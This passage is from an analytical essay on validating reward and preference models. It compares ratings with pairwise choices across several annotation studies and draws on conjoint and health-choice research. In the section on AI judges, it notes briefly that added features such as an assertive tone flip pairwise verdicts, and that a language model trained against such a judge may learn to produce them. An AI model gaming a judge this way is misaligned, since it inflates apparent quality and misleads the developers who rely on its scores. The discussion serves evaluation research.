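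The objection also applies to some judgments more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a range from no preference to stable preferences, and expect many comparisons between clearly good and clearly bad responses to reflect stable ones. In a harder case, one annotator rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it that a model can reasonably learn. They object when the variation follows the wording of the question or the order of the options, because a model should not learn those effects.

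Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1993 that, for unfamiliar questions, survey designers should help people construct a preference deliberately, by considering each quality in turn and then deciding how much each should count. A developer could use judgments made this way as the target when no natural decision exists. The result would still depend on the procedure, so anyone reporting the model's accuracy would need to describe that procedure.

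## AI responses judged in more than one format

To measure how much the format of a question affects judgments of AI responses, researchers need answers to two different questions about the same responses. Bansal and colleagues collected such answers in 2023 and reported that ratings and choices disagree on about 60% of pairs. Their data support a weaker claim than this figure suggests, and do not show that most preference labels would change if developers asked a different question.

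The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model far weaker than current ones. The responses averaged about 50 words. Four annotators compared the responses in each pair and could answer "equal", and four annotators rated each response on its own from 1 to 7. Bansal and colleagues combined the answers of three annotators in each format, then checked whether the higher-rated response was also the one chosen in the comparison. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of results.

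| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2) and different results for the other 59.4%.

### What the 60% contains

Ratings and choices would agree on some pairs even if they were unrelated. Ratings gave a tie on 40.8% of pairs and choices on 30.9%, so by chance both would give a tie on about 12.6% (0.408 × 0.309). Adding the probability that both favor the same response brings chance agreement to 33%, not far below the actual 40.6%. Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.406 − 0.330)/(1 − 0.330), or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement.

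In 45.0% of pairs, about three quarters of all disagreements, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, which is not a preference reversal. Some of these ties may come from how the researchers combined annotators' answers. When they measured agreement between annotators, they averaged three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, responses with average ratings of 5.3 and 4.7 would both have been rounded to 5 and counted as a tie.

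Both formats produced a winner in 208 pairs (41.5%), and the winners differed in 71 of those (14.2% of all pairs). The reversal rate is therefore about 34%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 41%, compared with the 50% expected if the formats were unrelated.

A third is still a lot, but it doesn't show that the format caused the reversals. In the gambling experiments, most reversals ran in one direction, which noise could not explain. Here, "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels, so we can't use the similar rates of reversal in each direction (7.8% and 6.4%) to tell whether there was a systematic shift.

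### Different annotators and no repeated questions

Thirteen annotators made the choices and another 13 gave the ratings, so a reversal could reflect a difference between people. It could also be ordinary inconsistency, because the study had no retest within either format, and each pair's four choices came from four different people. Bansal and colleagues redrew the three annotators several times, and the disagreement rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. The 60% figure is therefore stable for these annotators, but the redraws don't show what causes the disagreement.

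Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth annotator's choices with the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, which provides a rough benchmark. Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%, so the ratings agreed with the choices about as well as another annotator's choices did.

This comparison makes the cross-format result look slightly better than it is. The cross-format result measures agreement between two panels of three, whereas the benchmark measures agreement between one person and a panel, and panels are less noisy. If the format made no difference, the two panels should have agreed somewhat more than 62.7% of the time. The rates of ties may also differ, and chance gives at least 50% agreement under this scoring rule. A format effect is plausible, but these data can't separate it from disagreement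 among annotators.

In a third set of judgments, annotators rated both responses from 1 to 7 while seeing them side by side. The order implied by these ratings also differed from the order implied by the separate ratings, in 58% of pairs. Seeing the responses together may matter as much as switching from ratings to choices, as Hsee's dictionary experiment would suggest. Alternatively, any two rounds of annotation on these pairs might differ about this much.

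Responses were 1.58 rating points apart on average when the same response won in both formats, and 1.28 when the winner changed. Noise and a format component would both make the winner more likely to change when responses are nearly equal, so the smaller gap isn't evidence for one over the other.

The annotators' explanations are more suggestive. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named two people once each. Neither response included a blank. The first briefly asked which person was better at peeling oranges, and the second told a rambling story and gave away the answer. Of three annotators comparing the two, two chose the second, one because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". Three others, who rated each response alone, gave the first 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke so many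 instructions.

The choosers seem to have looked for a difference between the responses, while the raters checked each one against the instructions. But this is a selected example with six people. The paper's abstract also describes the opposite pattern, in which raters reward dense responses and choosers reward accuracy, so the examples don't show a consistent shift.

Response length had little to do with these disagreements. Chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise steadily with length. The researchers caution that people may prefer longer responses in other settings.

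### Which selector wins depends on the question

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format used for training affects later evaluations. They trained one reward model on choices and another on ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. People compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, either by choosing between them or by rating each alone. A response won if people chose it or rated it higher, and ties counted as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points selection by each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

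| Selector trained on | Gain when people chose | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The choice-trained selector was well ahead when people chose between responses and slightly behind when they rated them. Format components would produce this pattern. A developer who tested only with choices would conclude that choice data were clearly better for training.

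The numbers are too uncertain to establish the crossover. A win rate from 553 instructions has a 95% margin of up to about 4 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 6 if they are independent. The choice-trained selector's lead of 5.9 points under choices is about equal to that margin, and its deficit of 0.7 under ratings is well within it. The crossover, a change of 6.6 points from +5.9 to −0.7, has a margin of about 8. The true margins are probably smaller because all the evaluations used the same instructions, but calculating them would require the result for each instruction. The safest reading is that choices gave some evidence for the choice-trained selector, while ratings gave no evidence for either selector.

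The training labels came from GPT-3.5 because the human dataset was too small. Human judges would favour the selector trained on the matching question only if people and GPT-3.5 shared part of the format component. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen to a reward model trained on human choices.

### Both questions in one sitting

Having the same people answer both questions removes one source of disagreement. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had each annotator rate two responses for helpfulness and other qualities, then say which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference, which seems hard to reconcile with 60% disagreement.

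However, the procedure made agreement likely. Annotators could see both responses when they rated them, so the ratings could already be comparisons. Someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 3 will be inclined to choose the one rated 4, if only to be consistent.

The researchers also cleaned the data by keeping the three most similar of the three to five preference answers for each pair and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart. This raised agreement between annotators, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, from 0.489 to 0.843. The 0.90 correlation uses preferences averaged over the three retained answers, so it overstates how closely one annotator's choice follows the ratings.

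Even under these conditions, annotators had an overall preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so their choices showed differences that the ratings missed. Many of the rating ties in Bansal and colleagues' table may likewise hide differences that people would notice if they had to choose.

Annotators also favoured the second response in both formats. They preferred the second in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. In their ratings, the second was more helpful in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour what they read last. If reading order is the cause, both formats share a bias of about 5 percentage points.

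Wang and colleagues had both ratings and choices for the same responses, so they could compare the two kinds of reward model without differences in the data affecting the result. They tested both kinds on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry on choices | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, pairs weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
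| Regression first, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best model trained on each format scored almost the same, 93.0 and 92.7, a difference well within sampling error. Training on ratings first and choices afterwards did slightly better, and a further adjustment to the model raised its score to 94.1. This fits the idea that each format contains information the other lacks, but the combined model also had more training, and the improvement is small.

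RewardBench's labels mostly reflect correct answers, appropriate refusals and obvious differences in quality, not fresh choices or ratings by annotators like those who produced the training data, so it isn't a cross-format test. Two models could score equally well on it and still make different predictions about close pairs. The results do show that a developer deciding which annotations to pay for can train a good reward model from either format.

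### Experts judging the same paintings twice

The most careful comparison of ratings and choices concerns images. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories. In each category, the five experts rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, the same five compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed. (Zhao and colleagues write that Bansal and colleagues also used the same annotators for both formats, but that study used 13 different people for each.)

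To compare agreement fairly, the researchers converted the ratings into results for the same 612 pairs. If an expert gave one painting a 4 and another a 3, the first won, and equal ratings became a tie. Agreement among the five experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several judges), was 0.306 for the converted ratings and 0.373 for the choices. All five gave the same answer on 28.7% of pairs when they rated and 42.4% when they chose.

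Besides the question itself, the order of the tasks and the experts' use of the scale could have contributed to the gap. The experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they chose, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of familiarity. The experts also differed widely in how they used the scale. One gave an extreme score (1 or 5) to 10% of paintings, and another did so for 81%. An expert who mostly uses two scores will produce many ties, which will conflict with the answers of colleagues who used the whole scale. To limit this problem, the researchers showed all the experts reference paintings for each score before the rating phase and kept them available throughout.

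This study retested its experts by showing each of them 30 pairs twice during the choice phase. They gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time, depending on the expert. All were therefore at least as consistent as the respondents in the conjoint surveys, and most were more consistent.

Zhao and colleagues also provide something close to a cross-format validation. They trained a model to score paintings, using labels derived from an AI model's pairwise judgments. The trained model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.709 with a combined expert score, whose order comes mainly from the experts' choices, and 0.621 with the experts' average ratings.

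Some of that drop must come from noise. When the researchers split the panel in two and compared the rankings, the halves correlated 0.836 for choices and 0.757 for ratings. The standard adjustment for the full panel's size raises these to about 0.91 and 0.86. If only noise differed between the formats, the model's correlation should have fallen from 0.709 for choices to about 0.69 for ratings, because it scales with the square root of the reliability. The actual drop was larger, which is consistent with a format component. However, each category has only 50 paintings, so sampling error could explain some of it.

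The same training method came first against both the combined scores and the ratings, so a developer choosing between the methods could have used either format. However, the model's measured agreement with expert judgment differed noticeably between the two formats.

### The same words read and heard

*Same Words, Different Judgments* compares how people rate AI responses when they read them and when they hear them, using 100 prompts with two responses each from the PRISM dataset. About nine people read each response, about nine others heard it in a synthetic voice, and both groups rated it from 1 to 100. Based on average ratings, readers and listeners preferred the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, which is hardly better than chance.

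Noise alone probably can't explain agreement as low as 53%. The reliability of the average ratings was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. If the differences between paired responses were equally reliable and both groups shared the same underlying preferences, the averages would correlate at √(0.74 × 0.81), or about 0.77. The arcsine formula from the previous section converts that into 78% agreement. With 100 prompts, the interval around 53% runs from about 43% to 63%, well below 78%.

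The calculation may overestimate expected agreement. It uses reliability measured over all 200 responses, some of which answered easier prompts or were plainly better than most, and differences between two answers to the same prompt may be less reliable. If the reliability of those differences were only 0.4, expected agreement would fall to 63%, just inside the interval. Agreement also rose when both groups had strong preferences, so some of the 47 conflicts are probably close calls.

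Of the 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, 68% had different winners in text and audio, compared with 35% of the rest. Everyone read the earlier conversation as text, so listeners had to connect a spoken answer to a written exchange. This may have made it harder to judge whether the answer followed from that exchange.

After rating both responses, participants also said which one they preferred. When they stated a preference, their two ratings differed by an average of 41.7 points for readers and 27.9 points for listeners. A developer who converts ratings into choices by treating any gap under 30 points as a tie would therefore discard more real preferences from listeners than from readers.

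If a developer trains a voice assistant on judgments of written answers, even a perfect score on held-out text judgments might be little evidence that the preference model can predict which spoken answers people prefer.

### What people say they want

A questionnaire about priorities is another way to ask for a preference, and a developer might hope to validate a preference model by checking whether it rewards what people say matters to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well stated priorities match judgments of actual responses, using 1,396 PRISM participants. Before their conversations, the participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety from 0 to 100. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models.

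Of all the measured features, length had the strongest association with ratings, although the questionnaire had no question about it. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher, after accounting for which model wrote them. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings about 2 points lower.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people rewarded the qualities they had called important. They first measured each quality from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words to measure factuality. Participants who cared more about a quality gave hardly any more weight to its text measure than others did. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

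The text measures were poor, so these results are weak evidence that people don't know what they want. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants thought a response was. Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, based on how other participants had perceived each language model. Someone who valued creativity, for example, did tend to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. The effect averaged 0.85 points and disappeared when the researchers matched people's priorities with the wrong qualities.

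Participants' specific requests in earlier conversations predicted how much weight they gave length in later ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

Personal information did little to help predict which response a person would rate higher. A model that used the same weights for everyone got 65.8% of held-out pairs right. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and in one version accuracy fell by 0.23 percentage points. Written feedback produced the largest gain of any kind of personal information, 0.13 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24 without correcting for the dozen kinds tried. Switching to a more flexible model without personal information added 1.11 points.

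These participants' preferences differed in stable ways, especially in the weight they gave to length, but the typical participant had only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of those conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of just 0.02. More judgments per person might help, but Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study, LiteraryTaste, in which 60 readers each compared 100 pairs of creative texts, and even there stated reading preferences were of limited use.

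The held-out pairs were derived from ratings of individual responses, so the test did not use people's direct choices between responses. This mattered for at least one result. Weights fitted to each person improved predictions of how high the ratings would be but not of their order, so personalisation would show a benefit if evaluated by rating error but not by pairwise accuracy.

### When the judge is an AI model

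AI judges make it easy to compare formats because they can answer any question about the same responses thousands of times. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge 42,000 pairs in both formats. The two formats disagreed on 58% of the pairs, about the same rate as with human judges. Ties were even more common than in the human data. Where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time.

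The crossover between selectors also appeared when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In one version of the experiment, the researchers converted the ratings into winners and losers and trained both reward models with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The choice-trained selector's win rate was 2.3 points higher than the rating-trained selector's when GPT-3.5 chose between responses, and 4 points lower when it rated them. Different loss functions therefore can't fully explain the crossover. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so the selectors were evaluated by the same model whose judgments they were trained on.

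In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) examined how easily irrelevant features mislead AI judges. They added features that the judge tends to favour but that don't make a response better, such as a more assertive tone. The added features reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only about 9% of absolute scores. A language model trained against such a judge may learn to produce these features.

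The experiment exploits weaknesses of AI judges, and a feature that sways a language model may leave a human reader unmoved or annoyed. Other biases differ greatly in size between people and AI judges. Wang and colleagues contrast the 5-point lean towards the second response in their human data with the position bias of 25% to 75% found earlier in AI judges.

The lower figure for absolute scores may also be partly due to the scale. A slight influence can reverse a close comparison, but it changes a score from 1 to 7 only if it is strong enough to move the score to the next point. Stable scores aren't necessarily useful, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would never change its verdict but couldn't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

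General agreement between people and AI judges doesn't show that format affects them in the same way. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 matched the majority choice of three annotators 60.5% of the time, nearly as often as a fourth person did. Two judges can agree that often within one format and still change their judgments in different directions when the format changes. To show that people are easier to distract when choosing than when rating, researchers would have to give people both tasks with the same altered responses.

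### Does higher agreement make choices better?

Experts agree more when they choose than when they rate, but that agreement does not show that the resulting ranking matches the target judgment. Zhao and colleagues come close to treating choices as the more accurate format in their combined score, where choices determine the order of the paintings and ratings mainly set the scale. Greater agreement does have a practical benefit, because a developer needs fewer annotators to get a stable ranking.

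A format that biases all annotators in the same direction can raise their agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose the target difference and noise stay as they were in the previous section's invented example, but the format component has a variance of 1 for choices and 0.25 for ratings, and the ratings are fine enough to avoid ties. Two annotators would then pick the same winner 79.5% of the time when choosing and 75.3% when rating. But an average over many annotators would match the target on 75.0% of pairs for choices and 85.2% for ratings.

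Nobody knows whether real choices and ratings resemble this example, because the variances can't be calculated from agreement alone. But reliable panels can contradict each other. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, readers and listeners both had fairly reliable average ratings but preferred different responses on 47 of 100 prompts. The reliability of readers' ratings is therefore no reason to use them to judge which response is better for users of a voice assistant.

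Zhao and colleagues have some evidence beyond agreement. Experts had discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. Rankings from choices put a painting from each group in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for rankings from ratings. This favours choices, though the groups came from similar expert judgments, and the discussions may have involved comparing paintings with one another. The test also covers broad differences in quality, not the close pairs where the formats are most likely to conflict.

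Choices also leave out information that some decisions require. A developer can use a comparison to decide which of two drafts to show, but needs a judgment of each draft by itself to decide whether either is good enough to send to a patient. For the second decision, ratings with modest agreement could be more useful than choices on which every annotator agreed.

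## Validation in consumer and health choice research

Researchers who study shopping and health care can compare a preference model's predictions with what people later buy or do. None of the AI-response studies described above made that comparison. For decades, consumer researchers have also tested whether a model fitted to one kind of question predicts answers to another, with mixed results.

The main methods are conjoint analysis, from market research, and the closely related discrete choice experiment, which is common in health economics. In both, the researcher describes each product or treatment by a short list of attributes, people judge the descriptions, and a model estimates from their answers how much each attribute contributes to an option's score. Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, used smartwatches that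 varied in colour, face shape, band and price. If a silver case raises a watch's score as much as a $40 discount does, the model implies the customer would pay $40 more for silver. Some conjoint surveys ask for ratings, but over 80% ask for choices. The usual model of those choices extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The probability of choosing an option is its exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all options.

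### Hit rates and shares

A holdout task looks to the respondent like any other question, but the researcher leaves it out when estimating the weights. In *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies*, Orme (2015), who works for a company that sells conjoint software, says two such tasks are enough to reveal a serious mistake in the data or analysis. Comparing two models takes about five if the models differ substantially, and perhaps 15 or more if they differ slightly.

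Researchers score the predictions in two ways. The hit rate is the share of holdout choices in which the person picked the option the model scored highest, so with two options it is the same as pairwise accuracy. The share error is the average gap between the predicted and actual percentage of people choosing each option.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C | Hit rate | Share error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
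| Actual choices | 50 | 30 | 20 | | |
| Model 1 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 70% | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0 points |

Model 1 correctly predicts the choices of all 50 of A's buyers, 15 of B's and 5 of C's, and it predicts A for everyone else. Model 2 is right about only 35, 15 and 10, but its mistakes cancel out in the totals. For example, it assigns ten of A's buyers to B and ten of B's buyers to A. Model 1 is therefore better for a shop recommending a machine to each customer, and Model 2 is better for a factory deciding how many of each to make. Jha's two pools of annotators ranked the language models identically because their differences also cancelled out.

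A model can also do well on holdout tasks because the survey makes them easy. Orme describes respondents who insist on one brand. If every question offers exactly one Visa card, someone who wants only a Visa will always pick it, and a model that has learned nothing else about her will predict all her holdout choices. But a real market offers several Visa cards with different fees and interest rates, and the model has no basis for predicting which she would take. Orme therefore recommends holdout tasks in which several options share a brand.

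### Changing the task between fitting and testing

Conjoint surveys usually vary the attributes independently, so some products are both better and cheaper than others. Such bargains are rare in real markets. *Conjoint Internal Validity Under Alternative Profile Presentations* (Green, Helsen and Shandler, 1988) found that weights predicted held-out judgments equally well whether or not they had been fitted to the same kind of product set, although researchers had suspected by the 1980s that weights fitted to unrealistic sets would predict badly in realistic ones.

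One explanation is that moderately wrong weights still put most pairs in the right order. Suppose two attributes deserve equal weight, but a model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If product differences on the two attributes are independent and equally variable, the model orders only about 6% of pairs wrongly, or about 13% if we exclude pairs in which one product is better on both attributes. Most of these errors are on close calls, where people's own answers are noisy, so a holdout test could easily miss the problem. Another explanation is that the mismatch Green and colleagues studied was in the mix of products. Scale compatibility and the prominence effect shift weights when the question changes, so they give no reason to expect problems from a different mix of products.

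Huber, Wittink and colleagues (1993) compared three kinds of question in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*. In a large national study, they collected people's direct statements about how much they valued each attribute, graded preferences between pairs of products, and judgments of complete product descriptions. They used these answers to predict choices. Models that combined several kinds of answer consistently predicted better than models based on one, and the most accurate model used all three. They concluded that each kind of question captures a different part of how people choose.

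This matches the prediction from the invented example with three formats, but a model fitted to three tasks also has more answers from each person, so some of the improvement could come from less noise.

Other studies kept the question the same but used incentive alignment, in which participants may receive a product that depends on their answers. This gives them a reason to answer as they would in a shop. *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (Ding, Grewal and Liechty, 2005) found that models fitted to such answers predicted new choices better than models fitted to hypothetical ones. *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025) is a meta-analysis of this evidence. It covers 12,980 participants and found an average improvement of 12% in prediction accuracy, according to *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, a summary from Schramm's university, OVGU.

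### The same weights at a different scale

Hauser and colleagues varied the stakes and the presentation. Each of their 1,044 respondents answered 16 questions used to fit the model. In each question, they chose one of three watches and then said whether they would buy it. Some saw text descriptions, and others saw realistic images that they could view from several angles. In each group, about half were told that one person in 500 would receive a watch, cash or both, worth $500 in total, based on their answers. Three weeks later, everyone made one choice from 12 watches, with the option of buying none.

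The researchers were mainly interested in scale, which is the size of the weights relative to the noise in people's choices. A change in scale alone alters the predicted probabilities but not the hit rate. The table compares the least and most realistic surveys, with scale measured relative to the text survey.

| Survey | Scale in the survey | Scale in the later choice | Hit rate in the survey | Hit rate in the later choice |
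|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no incentive | 1.00 | 0.35 | 64% | 24% |
| Realistic images, incentive | 0.86 | 0.61 | 77% | 39% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the survey and 7.7% in the later choice, so part of the drop in hit rate comes from having more options. The drop in scale means people's choices looked more predictable in the surveys than they were later. In the text survey, a score difference of 2 between two watches implies that 88% of people would pick the higher-scoring one. At the later scale, that difference shrinks to 0.7, which implies 67%. For the realistic survey, the same calculation gives a drop from 88% to 80%.

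The text survey had the higher scale, so a researcher who took that as a sign of good data would have preferred it. Hauser and colleagues suggest that text is easier to answer consistently, which doesn't make the answers better at predicting what people will buy. Images helped more than incentives did, with a scale in the later choice of 0.53 for people who had seen images without an incentive and 0.41 for those who had an incentive without images.

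The change in scale affects business decisions even if the relative weights stay the same. Suppose one company already sells a silver watch, which about two thirds of people prefer to gold, and a second company is choosing a colour. At a high scale, customers reliably take the better offer, so two companies selling silver watches would force each other's prices down. At a scale of 0.8, the second company's profit index is 81.2 with gold and 72.7 with silver. At 0.4, customers respond less to small price differences, and the index is 106.6 with gold and 112.6 with silver. The more profitable colour changes at a scale of about 0.6. A company using the text survey would therefore choose gold if it used the scale from the survey, and silver if it used the scale from the later choice. Hauser and colleagues estimate that the wrong choice could cost the second company over $100 million in a market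 the size of Apple's in 2016.

However, the later choice wasn't a purchase, and Hauser and colleagues had to assume that it resembled one. The choice also differed from the survey in several ways, including the delay and the number of watches, so the experiment doesn't show which difference lowered the scale. Part of the drop may come from errors in the survey's relative weights rather than from extra noise. Such errors make predictions miss more often, and a lower scale then fits better because it makes the predictions less confident. The lower hit rate after the text survey suggests that this happened.

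### When more questions make prediction worse

Researchers usually prefer long surveys because each answer adds information. In *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, Li, Krefeld-Schwalb, Wall and colleagues (2022) argue that people also adapt to a long run of similar questions by developing shortcuts that suit the survey. Their example is an earlier study in which each person made 144 choices between $20 immediately and a larger sum later. Since the $20 never changed, people could ignore it and work out how many dollars they would earn per day of waiting. This shortcut makes their answers quick and consistent, but few financial decisions outside the laboratory are structured so conveniently.

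Li and colleagues tracked the mouse movements of 300 people who made 16 choices between sooner and later payments, then repeated them with slightly altered amounts. Some saw the delays in days and others in hours, such as 2 days or 48 hours. The trade-offs were identical, so if the two groups came to search for information differently, that would show they had adapted to the display. In other studies, the researchers compared preferences measured in surveys with credit scores and an index of everyday behaviour, and tracked people's eye movements during a conjoint survey. People increasingly relied on methods specific to the task. For both payment choices and conjoint surveys, the measured preferences predicted other behaviour best after as few as seven questions.

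A simple calculation shows how more data could hurt. Suppose a shopper's true weight for some attribute is w, and each answer gives an estimate of it with a noise variance of 1. The weight she uses rises by 0.08 with every question, and the researcher averages the estimates. After n questions, the expected squared error is

error = 1/n + (0.04(n − 1))²

The first term is noise, which shrinks as n grows, and the second comes from adaptation. The error is 1 after one question, falls to 0.20 after seven and rises to 0.42 after 16. These numbers are invented, but they show why an ordinary holdout task could miss that rise. If the researcher held out a seventeenth question, the shopper would answer it with a weight of w + 1.28. The squared error in estimating that weight would be 1.22 after seven questions and 0.52 after 16, so the longer survey would look better.

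Some practice is still useful. Orme reports that answers to the first few questions are the noisiest, and that people rely more on brand early in a survey and more on price later. Huber and colleagues found that judgments of complete product descriptions predicted choices better when people had done other tasks first. These findings are consistent with predictive accuracy peaking after a handful of questions. The warm-up tasks in the Huber study also asked different kinds of question, which may have helped people work out what they wanted without teaching them a shortcut for one layout.

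### What people did afterwards

The strongest test of a model is whether it predicts behaviour. Wlömert and Eggers (2016), in *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis*, surveyed people about a new service and asked them five months after its launch whether they had adopted it. Incentive alignment made the predictions more accurate, as did the dual-response format, which asks people to choose an option and then asks whether they would really buy it. Using both brought no further gain.

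*Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) studied Dutch parents of newborns before hepatitis B vaccination became routine for all children. The parents compared hypothetical situations that differed in attributes such as what they knew about side effects and whether their friends were vaccinating. They also stated how certain they were that they would vaccinate. Four weeks later, the researchers offered the vaccine to parents who had agreed to a follow-up study, then checked the national vaccination register, which let them compare predictions with decisions for 247 families.

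| | Model predicted vaccination | Model predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Parents vaccinated | 191 | 17 |
| Parents did not vaccinate | 33 | 6 |

The model correctly predicted the choices of 197 of the 247 families, or 80%. But 208 families vaccinated, so predicting that every family would vaccinate would have been right 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. The model identified six of the 39 families who didn't vaccinate.

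The real offer also differed from the survey because an ethics board required the researchers to tell parents that insurance covered any harm from the study. This notice may have frightened some parents, and the model had no attribute for it. The 247 families were better educated and more favourable to vaccination than the other respondents, so the model had few refusals to predict. Lambooij and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a vaccine that more people decline.

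Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, searched for every study that had compared predictions from these experiments with real health decisions. They found only eight, and six had enough data to combine. Across 844 decisions, the models were right 75% of the time. In the pooled estimates, they correctly predicted 88% of decisions to take up a service or product but only 34% of decisions not to. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds of decision, was 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

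Quaife and colleagues call the predictions reasonable, but 75% accuracy may be hardly better than always predicting take-up. They report that 65% of the errors were false predictions of take-up, so the remaining errors were about 74 people who took up a service when the model predicted they wouldn't. If those were 12% of everyone who took one up, about 617 of the 844 did so, and always predicting take-up would have been right about 73% of the time. This estimate is rough because it combines raw counts with a pooled percentage.

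Models do better when the test is another survey question. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019) reports correct predictions for more than 93% of choices in a task designed to resemble a real medical decision, using models that allowed for differences between people. But the validation choice was also hypothetical, and the paper describes the result as partly internal and partly external validation. The health conditions and models differed from those in the meta-analysis, so the gap between 93% and 75% doesn't measure the effect of asking about a decision instead of observing it, but using one figure in place of the other would be misleading.

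People's choices in a study are not always closer to their behaviour than their other answers are. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), a meta-analysis, found that hypothetical answers overstated what people really paid. Indirect methods such as conjoint analysis, in which people choose among priced products, overstated it more than direct questions, which ask people to name an amount. Many researchers had expected the indirect methods to be more accurate.

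### Applying this to text

AI developers can adopt several of these practices without knowing which qualities of a response matter. One is to compare a reward model with a trivial rule, as the vaccination study shows. If always choosing the longer response matches 70% of held-out choices, a reward model that matches 72% is only slightly better than that rule. The dual-response format would also be easy to adopt. After picking the better of two drafts, an annotator could say whether she would send it.

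Developers could also test a model some weeks later on a choice among a dozen responses, as Hauser and colleagues did with watches. If only the scale of the model's scores changed, developers would need to refit it, but best-of-n selection wouldn't be affected. Real consequences are harder to arrange. Annotators gain little from a good answer to someone else's question, but people who ask their own question and have to act on the answer have a reason to choose carefully.

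Annotators may adapt too. Zhao and colleagues' experts each compared 612 pairs of paintings, far more than the seven questions after which prediction peaked in the consumer studies. Texts vary more than the rows of a conjoint table, so annotators have fewer fixed numbers to ignore, but they could still learn to skim for length or formatting. A developer can check for this by comparing early and late judgments from the same session. Early judgments may be noisy, so a change wouldn't show which judgments were better. The developer would also need a test outside the session.

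Other parts of conjoint research depend on having a fixed list of attributes. Hauser and colleagues could change a watch from silver to gold without changing anything else, then compare the weight of colour between surveys. Attributes of text are harder to separate. Making an answer more polite may also make it longer and less direct, and people may disagree about which of those changes they responded to. A developer can measure selected features, but such measures can be poor, as Chen and colleagues' count of numbers and capitalised words was for factuality.

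For the same reason, Green and colleagues' result is less reassuring about reward models. Roughly correct weights can still work for a new mix of products when the same few attributes describe all of them. A reward model can learn to use a feature that happened to accompany good answers in its training data, such as a confident tone, and that feature may accompany bad answers elsewhere. Sixteen questions about four attributes can also reveal a good deal about one customer's weights, whereas a reward model has to learn what matters in text from many people's judgments. It therefore still needs to be tested on a new mix of responses, even if the response format stays the same.

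## Tests by what happens when the model is used

A reward model can be tested by measuring the quality of the responses it selects, or of those a language model writes after training on the reward model's scores. This is the nearest equivalent to comparing a forecast with real purchases, and it is useful because a reward model can predict held-out judgments well and still select poor responses.

### How a few overrated responses decide the outcome

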